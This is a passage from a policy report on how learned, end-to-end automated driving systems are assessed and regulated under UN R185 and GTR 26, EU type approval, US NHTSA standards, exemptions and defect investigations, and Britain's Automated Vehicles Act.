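An end-to-end model can take such a test as easily as a modular system, since the assessor needs only the gap, the two speeds and the outcome. But someone has to write a model like this for every kind of scene. R185 covers cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), and is not limited to one use or type of road. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that the new texts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria and more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service.

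R185 and GTR 26 contain essentially the same technical requirements. The clauses quoted below come from the draft GTR that the US government published for comment in January 2026. The drafters revised some provisions before the vote, including those on fallback and data recording (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

### The manufacturer's organisation

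Before an authority looks at how the car drives, the manufacturer needs a safety management system. Proposed amendments to the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describe what the authority should look for. The company's safety policy has to set out principles and objectives, acknowledge the risks throughout the system's life, and state who is responsible for safety. It also has to include evidence of the company's commitment and explain how staff become involved in a safety culture. The authority should also look at the competence and training of people who make safety decisions, and at the channels for passing on safety information.

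This is useful for assessing neural networks, although none of it is specific to them. An auditor can ask who decides which recordings enter the training set, who sets the rewards, and who can stop the release of a newly trained version. Many of the equivalent decisions in a conventional system appear in the code or the specification, but with an end-to-end model they may appear only in the company's records.

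The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers selling in the United States, objects that rules about processes depend on the judgment of the people involved and set no minimum level of performance. A company with excellent procedures can indeed train a system that drives badly, but the texts also require tests and a safety case. Tests of the finished car miss much of a learned system's design, so auditing a company's processes is more useful here than for most vehicle parts.

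### The system and its operating conditions

The manufacturer must also describe the driving system and the operational design domain of each feature. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, quotes the GTR's definition of an automated driving system as "the collective hardware and software" that can continuously perform the whole driving task. That task includes perception, decisions, planning and control, but not the choice of destination or route. Both a single network and a chain of modules can fit this definition.

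The texts distinguish features that need a fallback user, who must take over on request, from features that do not. In both cases, the car has to manage the limits of its operational design domain. A robotaxi service might be limited to one district, roads with a 60 km/h limit and weather without snow. Conventional software can check the district and the speed limit against a map. Thickening fog is harder to detect because an end-to-end model may keep producing trajectories as its view deteriorates, without any sign that they have become less reliable. A developer can add a separate fog detector, but the system's safety then also depends on that detector.

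### Can an end-to-end model meet the behavioural requirements?

The requirements cover normal, critical and failure situations, as Shoosmiths' *UN Automated Driving Regulation* explains. Most are short and general. An end-to-end model could probably meet them, but the manufacturer would find it hard to prove that the model meets some of them.

Clause 4.1.2.1, one of the strictest in the draft GTR, requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions". Testing cannot prove that a system will never cause one, whatever its architecture. The Alliance objects that this absolute wording takes no account of obscured sensors, unpredictable road users or stopping distances. The word "cause" addresses part of this objection. The driving behaviour may not be the cause if a pedestrian steps out too late for any car to stop, though it arguably is if the car was going too fast for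 a street lined with vans. Obscured sensors are a harder case because they are part of the driving system.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE proposed a clarification in May that would require a root cause analysis after any collision in road testing or in the authority's own tests before approval. If the driving system played a part, the manufacturer would have to provide evidence that it had addressed the causes in the final version. The developer of an end-to-end model can replay the scene with small changes until it finds the condition that triggers the failure, such as low sun behind a pedestrian. It can then train the model on more such scenes and show that the new version brakes. But it usually can't identify a faulty step in the calculation, so the authority would have to decide whether this weaker explanation counts as a root cause. Retraining may also change how the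 car behaves in other situations, so some earlier test results may no longer hold.

The system also "shall comply with traffic rules" as they apply where the car is driving. Turning right at a red light is legal in most of the United States but generally forbidden in Europe, so the developer of an end-to-end model has to supply local recordings, tell the model which country it is in, or have separate software block the turn. The Alliance says maintaining different software versions for every jurisdiction is impracticable. An authority can test common rules one at a time, but rules that call for judgment, such as driving at a speed suited to the conditions, are hard to turn into a test for any architecture.

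Another clause, quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), requires the system to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. An assessor can see how an end-to-end model responds but not necessarily what it detects. If the car does not slow for a dummy deer beside the road, the model may have missed the deer or treated it as irrelevant, and these two faults need different fixes.

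In May, during the drafting, a representative of Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". GRVA's experts noted that an annex already lists animal behaviours as specifically as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. They left the proposal for a later meeting.

Some requirements are easier to test. When a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity", which an assessor can check by measuring impact speeds on a track. The car must also give the user immediate feedback on whether a feature was successfully activated. Ordinary software can do this without the driving model.

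If something fails or a fallback user does not respond, the car may have to bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", typically a controlled stop. Existing diagnostics can detect a failed camera and trigger the manoeuvre. But an end-to-end model can make a serious mistake while every component works as designed, and no fault code will appear. The manufacturer then needs either an independent check on the model's output or strong evidence that such mistakes are rare.

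### Tests, safety case and audit

The manufacturer must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. The rules on simulation are detailed, and the January draft covered the qualifications of some of the people who run the tools. But the Alliance complains that the texts contain no benchmark for when validation is sufficient. This is a serious gap for a learned driving model, because its manufacturer can always generate more simulated scenes without knowing whether they are the ones that matter.

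These results go into a safety case, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes as a set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. One claim might be that the car can drive safely past parked vehicles at up to 50 km/h. The argument would cover why the chosen tests represent streets with parked vehicles, and the evidence would be the test results. A later section covers how to build a safety case for an end-to-end model.

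Under R185, the approval authority audits the safety management system, reviews the safety case and can run confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's claims against the car's behaviour. Countries that implement GTR 26 may give the review to a designated assessor. The authority does not repeat the whole validation, so it has to choose its tests well. For example, it might look for streets and weather that the manufacturer's simulations barely cover.

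The assessment rules still have gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain submitted a paper in September listing requirements in R185 that have no specific assessment and assessments that have no corresponding requirement. Two competent authorities could therefore check different things before issuing equivalent certificates.

Mutual recognition makes this a concern for other countries too. In January, Switzerland asked GRVA whether R185's rules on the competence of approval authorities also apply to authorities that receive an approval. Britain replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it. This is reasonable, since a receiving country does not repeat the assessment, but that country then depends on another authority's ability to judge simulations, statistics and training methods. By contrast, each EU government could choose whether to recognise the Dutch exemption for Tesla.

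### A benchmark without a number

Both texts rest on the principle that a driving system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports. Sidley points out that the GTR does not mandate a technology or set objective, quantitative performance requirements. The same is true of R185.

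Car suppliers and some researchers see this openness as an advantage. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European suppliers' association CLEPA, praises the framework for focusing on outcomes and not depending on any particular technology or feature. Siddartha Khastgir, in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), expects the approach to prevent the fragmented rules that have made extra work for developers. R171, by contrast, sets precise limits, some of which suit a hand-built planner much better than a learned one. A fixed threshold could also become obsolete as systems improve, or encourage developers to train systems just to pass the test.

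The objection is that it is unclear exactly what a manufacturer has to prove. The Alliance says the comparison with a human driver lacks objective measurement criteria, and Consumer Reports (2026) calls the comparison insufficient without them. The Alliance proposes scenario-based measures developed with industry, and it supported adopting the GTR in the meantime. Consumer Reports instead wants enforceable standards and independent assessment, so that someone other than the manufacturer reviews the safety case. Under R185, the approval authority does this, so the concern about independent review mainly applies to countries that use self-certification.

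The choice of benchmark can matter a lot when the pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. R157's reference driver, which its drafters intended for motorways, would need almost 30 metres to stop and would hit the pedestrian at about 27 km/h. A driver with the same reactions who had slowed to 40 km/h because of the parked vans would stop almost 4 metres short. A manufacturer that models only a human's reactions could therefore count a 27 km/h collision as equal to competent driving, while one that also models caution would need its car to avoid the collision.

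The wording proposed for the guidance leaves this choice to the manufacturer. Under the proposal, the competent and careful driver is a general comparator, and manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply it. They can use data on a population of drivers, a model of good behaviour, or both, and no method has priority. If they use population data, they should also select and interpret it suitably, since an average that includes drunk or distracted drivers would set a low standard.

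Leaving the number open is defensible in a first regulation that covers so many kinds of vehicle. It would matter less if authorities published the benchmark they accepted for each approval, because other governments and competitors could then see how "careful" had been interpreted. China's delegate told GRVA in January that her country's regulation would build on the draft GTR but add more detailed provisions. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the UN texts as the beginning of an evolving framework, not definitive validation of the technology.

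### When the texts take effect

R185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, seven months after the Geneva vote. Under the timetable in a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July 2026, parties to the 1958 Agreement have six months from the notice to object. If no more than one-fifth object, the regulation is considered adopted and enters into force on the same date. In June, UN News (2026) expected R185 to enter into force in about a month, while CLEPA expected implementation around late 2026 or early 2027.

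Objections are unlikely to block the regulation. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the Agreement has 62 parties, so at least 13 would have to object. More than half of the parties voted in June, and the vote was unanimous. A government can still reject the regulation for itself or delay applying it.

GTR 26 became a global technical regulation on 24 June, when 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted for it. National rulemaking comes next, so carmakers have no single date from which they must comply. A party that decides it cannot incorporate the text notifies WP.29 of the reason in writing, according to a US notice in the Federal Register (2026).

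WP.29 will probably adopt the accompanying guidance and interpretation document after R185 takes effect. The document explains the requirements and gives examples of suitable evidence, but adds no obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GRVA sent a revised draft to WP.29 for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A manufacturer that applies for approval in February 2027 will have to work from a draft. Some governments wanted the document earlier, but others worried that a faster timetable would disrupt their national consultations.

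GRVA has also set up a workshop, co-chaired by Canada, France and Japan, where experts can compare interpretations and recommend amendments. The drafters are planning a second phase of work, and the candidate topics include a Japanese proposal on end-to-end systems, which a later section covers.

### One driving model, several carmakers

Under R185, authorities approve a vehicle with regard to its driving system, which suits a carmaker that develops its own software. If a supplier such as Wayve sells one driving model to three carmakers, each carmaker needs an approval for its own vehicles. Authorities may then have to assess much of the same evidence three times.

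In October, Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency presented a paper with initial ideas for approving a driving system as a separate technical unit. This existing form of approval lets a supplier get equipment certified before a carmaker installs it. The paper draws on examples from lighting, tyres, glazing and fuel systems. The expected benefits are independent audits of the supplier and fewer repeated assessments. The paper also identifies three difficulties: dividing the requirements, suppliers withholding information, and unclear legal responsibility.

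A driving model depends on the rest of the car much more than a tyre does. A camera mounted half a metre higher on a van may capture a child behind parked cars whom a hatchback's camera would miss, and a loaded van may respond differently to the same braking command. With a modular system, a supplier could seek approval for the planner and leave each carmaker to validate perception. An end-to-end model has no boundary between perception and planning, so the practical dividing lines are the sensor data entering the model and the path or commands leaving it, both of which depend on the vehicle.

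The British paper suggests a flexible approach in which the supplier and carmaker share the safety management requirements, and validation still takes place in vehicles. An authority might audit the supplier's training process once, then check each new vehicle's sensors, brakes and overall behaviour. This could save considerable work, but the parties would have to agree in advance who investigates a crash. Otherwise, the supplier could blame the camera's position while the carmaker blames the model, which it may never have been able to inspect.

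### The EU's own regulation

Before R185, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) created an EU type-approval procedure for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It covers three uses: carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, travelling between fixed points on a predefined route, and automated valet parking. A robotaxi confined to part of a city can fit the first use, but a private car that drives itself anywhere in Europe fits none of them. Like R185, the regulation needed interpretation, and *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites a 2024 report on the subject by the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

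Vehicles approved under this scheme can be exempt from certain other type-approval rules, but only as a small series of up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year across the EU. That is enough to start services in several cities, but low for a company that wants to expand as robotaxi operators have in the United States and China. Private fleets there reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by CTV News. An operator wanting 5,000 cars of one type would have to spread the registrations over four years.

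The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since 24 March, prepares for lifting that limit, starting with valet parking. One of the Commission's reasons is that revised UN rules on steering and braking now allow vehicles that switch between manual and automated driving to meet the ordinary whole-vehicle requirements, so those with valet parking no longer need the small-series exemptions.

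The amendment is more concrete than R185. It caps the speed of automated parking at 30 km/h and lists tests in which an assessor places an object in the car's path, for example behind a curve or just after the start of a ramp. The system must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path ahead. The manufacturer can make this requirement much easier to meet by choosing a lower speed for a cramped car park. A car that starts braking at 8 m/s² after 0.2 seconds needs about 6 metres to stop from 30 km/h, but only 1 metre from 10 km/h. Conventional software can enforce the lower speed, even if the driving model outputs a higher one.

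The tests use the "smallest relevant object", which the manufacturer specifies as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. This definition is somewhat circular, because a system that cannot recognise a crawling child could in principle be tested with a larger dummy. The approval authority can prevent this because it sets the pass/fail criteria and may demand additional scenarios.

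The amendment also matters for models built on other companies' work. A manufacturer must have arrangements with every organisation involved in developing its driving system to ensure that much of the required safety management extends to them. This is fairly straightforward for a contracted supplier. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a laboratory that released a general pretrained model for anyone to download, since such a laboratory may have no dealings with the carmaker.

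R185 can enter EU law either as a requirement for type approval or as an alternative to EU legislation, the two ways in which the EU's main vehicle approval law incorporates UN regulations (European Commission, 2025). If it becomes an alternative, manufacturers could choose between a UN approval and the procedure in Regulation 2022/1426. If it becomes a requirement, the Commission will have to decide how much of its own procedure to keep. The March amendment has already aligned several definitions with the UN framework.

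Approval of the driving system under R185 would not by itself remove the small-series limit of 1,500 vehicles. The Commission still has to lift that limit for robotaxis and delivery vehicles. A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may also still conflict with rules written for a human driver. WP.29's experts prepared 93 amendments to existing regulations, for adoption in June, to deal with such conflicts.

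## How does the United States regulate learned driving systems?

An American carmaker can sell an end-to-end driving model without first showing it to the federal government. The carmaker itself certifies that the vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), none of which tests how a car drives itself through traffic. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the standards, therefore deals with learned driving systems mostly after they reach the road, through crash reports, defect investigations and recalls.

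### What the manufacturer certifies

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) set requirements for equipment such as brakes, mirrors and lamps, and for how well a car protects people in a crash. The nearest thing to a driving test is FMVSS No. 127, which requires automatic emergency braking in light vehicles. It covers only emergency braking, and no federal standard tests whether a network that brakes well for a pedestrian will also stop at a red light. NHTSA plans to change the compliance date and test requirements of FMVSS No. 127, according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

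Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, shows how much self-certification leaves to the manufacturer. Tesla began commercial service with a few Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September 2026, having told NHTSA that they comply with all applicable standards. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency asks for the process and technical data behind the certification, including how far it relied on Tesla's judgment that some standards do not apply to such a car. Under type approval, an authority would have decided whether those standards applied before the car entered service.

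Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, tried the same approach earlier, certifying its own vehicle, which had no driving controls. NHTSA began investigating in 2022. According to Just Auto, the investigation effectively ended in 2025, when NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption.

### Removing the driver's equipment from the standards

Many standards were written for vehicles with a human behind the wheel. NHTSA is rewriting them one at a time, and in July 2026 its agenda listed eight rulemakings covering ten standards. In March it proposed that vehicles without manual controls need not display the gear position or meet the standards for windscreen wipers and defrosters. In June it proposed separate braking requirements for vehicles with and without manual controls.

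These changes allow new kinds of vehicle but do not assess the software that drives them. A car with no driver's seat doesn't need a sun visor for the driver, however well or badly the car drives. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* calls the March proposals an incremental step and says real safety standards for automated driving are further off.

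Some of the equipment may still matter to the software, however, because a dirty or fogged windscreen can obstruct a camera's view as well as a human's. In a March report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) described the wiper and defroster change as covering vehicles that have neither manual controls nor outward-facing cameras or sensors behind the windscreen. But the proposed wording that Sidley quotes exempts all vehicles without manual controls. Unless NHTSA narrows that wording, a robotaxi that relies on cameras behind its windscreen could be exempt from a federal requirement that helps keep their view clear.

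The planned change to the rear visibility standard comes closer to testing the driving system. The standard now checks whether a human can see test cylinders placed behind the car. For cars without a human driver, NHTSA intends to set functional requirements for detecting the cylinders. An end-to-end model may not produce a list of detected objects, so the test would have to infer detection from the car's behaviour, such as whether it reverses.

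### Could a federal standard test a learned driver?

On 10 March 2026, NHTSA announced that it was starting a rulemaking on performance requirements for automated driving systems, which it expects to lead to one or more new standards. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) sets out the statutory requirements for any such standard. The standard must meet a need for safety, be achievable in practice for manufacturers, and be worded objectively. Its test procedures must also be objective and let manufacturers confirm in advance that their vehicles comply.

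Objectivity is the hardest condition to satisfy when a model's behaviour varies between runs. When Chrysler challenged a crash-protection standard, a federal appeals court held in 1972 that a test is objective if it can give identical results when its conditions are exactly duplicated. The court faulted the government for specifying the crash dummy too loosely, which left room for variation in the test equipment. Much of the variation in tests of a learned driver also comes from the test setup, because small differences in light or position on a track change the network's input from run to run. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, unless the developer has it choose among trajectories at random.

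The simplest way NHTSA could deal with this is to specify the scene closely and require the car to pass every run. Suppose a model hits the dummy in 1% of runs. A manufacturer that runs the test ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure and may certify the car in good faith. NHTSA may then buy a car and see it fail on the first run. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by building in a margin, but an end-to-end model has no braking rule from which to calculate that margin, so the manufacturer has to estimate it from more runs.

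A second option is to permit some failures, such as one in 30 runs. The model with a 1% failure rate would then pass 96% of the time, but a model that fails 10% of runs would still pass 18% of the time. The test is objective in the sense that anyone can count the failures, but two laboratories could reach opposite verdicts on the same car. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this. More runs would separate good models from bad ones more reliably, but they would also cost more, which affects whether the standard is practicable.

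Replaying a simulated scene comes closest to repeating a test under identical conditions. The court would then have to ask whether the simulator is realistic enough, because a network that brakes for a computer-generated pedestrian may not brake for a real one. NHTSA's report to Congress describes research on simulation and on augmented reality, which mixes virtual and physical objects in a test. Augmented reality could put the same virtual pedestrian in front of a real car many times.

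A fixed, published scene may not meet the "need for safety" condition. It lets a manufacturer check compliance easily, but a developer can also train its model on that exact scene until it passes, with little benefit elsewhere. Secret scenes would prevent this, but manufacturers could not ensure compliance beforehand. A sensible compromise would be to publish a range of conditions, such as pedestrians who appear 20 to 40 metres ahead at any time of day, and require the car to pass under any conditions NHTSA chooses within that range. The range would need to be wide enough that training for the test would teach the model the skill being tested.

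In its agenda, as quoted by Sidley, NHTSA anticipates tests of "behavioral competencies" that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", and metrics to predict and track safety outcomes. The work is still at the pre-rule stage, in which the agency asks for comments on how to assess such vehicles. Sidley doubts that the standards will be final under the current administration.

Some of the supporting research also fits modular systems better. The report to Congress divides an automated driving system into perception, planning and control, and NHTSA wants to study the failures of these parts both separately and together. Only the combined assessment fully applies to a model with no boundary between perception and planning.

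### What the vote for GTR 26 obliges

The United States voted for GTR 26, so it must put the regulation through national rulemaking. NHTSA does not have to issue a binding rule, however, and until it does, the GTR imposes no duty on American manufacturers.

The Safety Act also makes the GTR hard to copy into a standard. Its benchmark, a competent and careful human driver, is not an objective test until someone turns it into numbers, as R157's reference driver does for motorway cut-ins. The safety case poses a similar problem because an assessor has to judge whether its arguments are convincing. NHTSA could more easily require manufacturers to hold certain documents than require them to pass a judgment-based review before selling a vehicle. The need for objective tests is perhaps the strongest legal reason to expect an American version of the GTR to differ considerably from R185.

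### Exemptions, and the conditions on Zoox

A manufacturer whose vehicle does not comply with a standard can apply for an exemption. Two routes matter for automated vehicles:

| | Special exemption (Section 30114) | General exemption (Section 30113, Part 555) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Research, demonstrations and five other listed purposes | Sale or other commercial deployment |
| Procedure | Application and decision letter | Public notice, comments and published decision |
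| Main condition | The use must fit a listed purpose | One of four statutory grounds, plus consistency with the public interest and the Safety Act |

Until April 2025, NHTSA gave special exemptions only to imported vehicles, which disadvantaged companies that built prototypes in the United States. More than 460 imported automated vehicles received these exemptions between 2016 and 2025. Zoox's exemption in August 2025 was the first for an American-built automated vehicle, and it allowed demonstration rides but not a commercial service.

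Zoox needed a general exemption to run a commercial service. NHTSA can grant one on any of four grounds: economic hardship, development of a new safety feature, development of a low-emission vehicle, or overall vehicle safety at least equal to that of compliant vehicles. It granted Zoox's application on the last ground in July 2026, waiving parts of eight standards, including those on rear visibility, brakes and glazing. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026), a Reuters story, reports a limit of 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years. Zoox may not sell them to the public.

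This ground for exemption is looser than the European test under Article 39, which uses the waived requirements as its benchmark. The American test compares the whole vehicle with a compliant one, so a manufacturer can in principle offset a weakness in one area with a strength in another.

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that Zoox's equipment performs better than the standards require, but that the agency still wanted assurance about how the automated driving system would behave. The agency was confident enough in the hardware to waive the standards, and it continues to oversee the driving system.

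That oversight works through operational authorisations. In the past, NHTSA attached conditions to general exemptions infrequently, and those conditions stayed fixed for the life of the vehicles. It found that fixed terms suit automated driving poorly, because a service may start at low speed in one district and later cover a whole city with different software. The exemption now contains one permanent condition, that the company must follow whatever operational authorisation is in force. NHTSA issues the first authorisation with the exemption and can then widen, narrow or rewrite its terms without repeating the full procedure. Zoox must also report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, and NHTSA will adjust the terms based on how the vehicles behave.

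For a learned driver, this is better than a single decision because NHTSA can use evidence from a small fleet when setting limits on a larger one. It also speeds up the first decision, since NHTSA only has to assess the system's present abilities. The drawback is that changes to the authorisation do not go through the notice and comment required for the original application. The public could comment on Zoox's application in March and April, but it may have less say when the service expands.

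The scheme also covers only vehicles that need an exemption. A company that fits its driving system to an ordinary car that keeps its steering wheel can certify the car and start operating it without operational authorisation. Federal scrutiny before deployment therefore depends mainly on the cabin controls, even if the driving model is identical. Tesla's Cybercab also falls outside the scheme, as long as the company's certification stands.

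### Crash reports and the missing denominator

NHTSA's main source of information about cars already on the road is its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The order requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. Before the order, the agency learned of such crashes from the press, the police or companies that chose to report them. An amendment in force since June 2025 ended the reporting requirement for types of crash that had rarely led to follow-up.

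From June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. These figures do not show which kind of system is safer, because the order does not supply the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. The order also requires companies to report some minor crashes involving automated systems that they would not have to report for Level 2 systems. In addition, a carmaker whose vehicles send data back to the company will learn of crashes that another company would miss.

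A report doesn't establish blame either. The data may include a robotaxi hit from behind at a red light, or a Tesla whose driver had switched on FSD shortly before crashing. Some crashes may also be missing. In one investigation, Tesla said that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying relevant crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

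NHTSA sees more detail about crashes than the public does. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were standing still in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons from the published reports, so readers cannot tell from them whether a car stopped because its network misread a shadow, which would suggest a fault in the model, or because its driver braked. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found further cases in the federal records and again questioned how much the public can learn from redacted reports.

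The order was designed to start investigations, and it has done that fairly well. Between June 2025 and July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up on reports contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The agency is now preparing a rule to make the reporting permanent.

### The investigations of Tesla

A defect investigation starts with a preliminary evaluation. If the concern remains, NHTSA moves to an engineering analysis, which Chakraborty (2026), in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, describes as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. A safety defect does not have to breach any standard, so this power reaches driving behaviour that the standards ignore. NHTSA has several proceedings on Tesla's automated and supervised driving:

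| Subject | Vehicles | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| FSD in fog, glare and dust | 3.2 million | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| FSD breaking traffic law | 2.9 million | Preliminary evaluation since October 2025 |
| Certification of the Cybercab | About 1,000 | Audit since September 2026 |
| Robotaxis speeding in school zones | About 1,000 | Petition under review since October 2026 |

The last of these, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), is based on a petition with three links to video footage. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

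NHTSA's most advanced investigation concerns nine Tesla crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) explains that Tesla introduced software to detect a degraded camera view when it began removing radar from its cars in 2021. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not recognise the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

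NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July 2026, is probably the clearest public example of what a regulator can ask about a learned system. It contains 24 numbered requests, many with long lists of sub-questions. For two versions of the visibility software, Tesla must give the size of the training, validation and test datasets, the number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust, and ten randomly selected training examples of each condition that triggers a warning. It must also count the correct warnings, false alarms and misses, and state the threshold at which the software acts.

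The threshold matters because reducing one kind of error usually increases another. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 video clips, 1,000 show a badly degraded view. With a low threshold, the software might flag 900 of those and also 450 of the 9,000 clear clips. With a higher threshold, it might flag 700 degraded clips and only 90 clear ones. Drivers would get 80% fewer needless warnings, but the software would miss 300 degraded views instead of 100. NHTSA asks Tesla to describe trade-offs of this kind that it observed when it worked to reduce false braking in poor visibility.

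NHTSA can ask such precise questions about the visibility check because each clip either warrants a warning or doesn't. The main driving model has no single correct output, since several paths through a junction may all be safe. An agency can still ask what data the model was trained on, but to count its errors, it would first need agreement on what an error is.

NHTSA also asks Tesla about "regressions", a term that Tesla often uses in its internal performance documents. In software, a regression usually means that something worked in an earlier version and fails in a later one. NHTSA requests Tesla's definition, any changes to it, and comparisons between software versions. It also asks for the miles driven in each mode by month, which are needed to calculate crash rates and are missing from the crash reports.

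The letter focuses just as much on the human driver. NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed the degraded-view alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk, including Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether each is accurate. Tesla's answers were due by 12 August, with fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

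NHTSA's other large investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most of them, the car entered a junction against a red light or moved into a lane for oncoming traffic. Since the driver remains responsible for obeying the law, NHTSA focuses on whether the car acts so unexpectedly that even an attentive driver has no time to step in. For example, a car may stop properly at a red light and then set off while it is still red, surprising a driver who has just seen it stop correctly.

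Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the problem might be repeatable. A learned model can evidently vary from run to run and still fail consistently in a particular place. Investigators can return to the junction to test a new software version, but success there is weaker evidence that the problem has been fixed. Tesla has taken action on the Joppa junction, but a model can improve there through extra training examples or corrected map data and still fail at a similar junction that nobody has reported.

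NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla must state how the system classified the traffic lights, signs and lane markings, whether those classifications were correct, whether they conflicted with map data, and what manoeuvre the system planned. These questions follow the stages of a modular system. If Tesla's records show that the system correctly classified a red light but drove through it, NHTSA will know that perception, as recorded, was not at fault. But in an end-to-end design, the recorded classification might come from a separate output that the driving decision did not depend on. The agency also asks how consistently the system obeys traffic law, which a few good runs could not show. Tesla got an extension to 13 April 2026 for part of its response.

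A European authority could ask a manufacturer most of these questions before approval, whereas NHTSA asks them when millions of equipped cars are already on the road. Those cars provide far more evidence of rare failures than a test programme could, but people are harmed in the crashes that provide it. NHTSA can then press for a recall, which for driving software often means an over-the-air update.

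### Guidance, bills and state permits

NHTSA has supplemented its binding standards and investigations with voluntary measures. Since 2017, its guidance has invited developers to publish assessments of their own safety. In January 2025, the agency proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme under which it would have reviewed and overseen participating automated vehicles, but it has since withdrawn the proposal. It is now revising narrower guidance on what information to submit when applying for a general exemption, with a section on automated driving. NHTSA asked for comments on this guidance in July.

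Current federal standards do not require a manufacturer to write a safety case, although NHTSA put the subject on the agenda of a workshop in November 2025. The SELF DRIVE Act, which the House was considering in March 2026, would forbid standards that require manual controls in vehicles built only for automated driving. NHTSA is already removing such requirements one standard at a time, and the bill's clause would remove them all at once. Neither change would set requirements for how well the vehicles drive. Unless Congress passes the bill before the new session in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

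States have more direct control over whether a driverless car may operate. New York requires a person behind the wheel of any vehicle driven on public roads. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the state's utilities commission to carry paying passengers. California can withdraw permits quickly. In October 2023, it suspended permits held by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

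California requires permits only for driving systems at SAE Level 3 or above. Tesla can therefore offer FSD Supervised to private drivers there without a permit, but it would need permits to run the same network in a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel.

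## How do Britain, China and Japan regulate them?

Britain, China and Japan check automated driving systems before the public can use them, whereas the US federal government mostly investigates afterwards. Britain has a detailed Act, but most of it is not yet in force. China has published two mandatory standards that take effect in 2027. Japan already has safety standards for automated driving equipment, and Nissan plans to launch a driver assistance system there that uses Wayve's foundation model.

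### Britain's self-driving test

The main British law, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, adds a national authorisation step after type approval. The government expects to use R185 at the type-approval stage. Authorisation then determines whether the car can drive itself safely and legally on British roads, so a car with an R185 approval from another country would still need authorisation.

To be authorised, a vehicle must pass the "self-driving test". It must have a feature designed to let it travel with nobody controlling it or watching the road ready to step in, and it must be able to do so "safely and legally". Under the Act, a vehicle travels "safely" if it drives to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if the risk of it committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The transport secretary decides whether a vehicle passes for particular places and circumstances, so a car might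 pass for central London but fail for Highland roads in winter.

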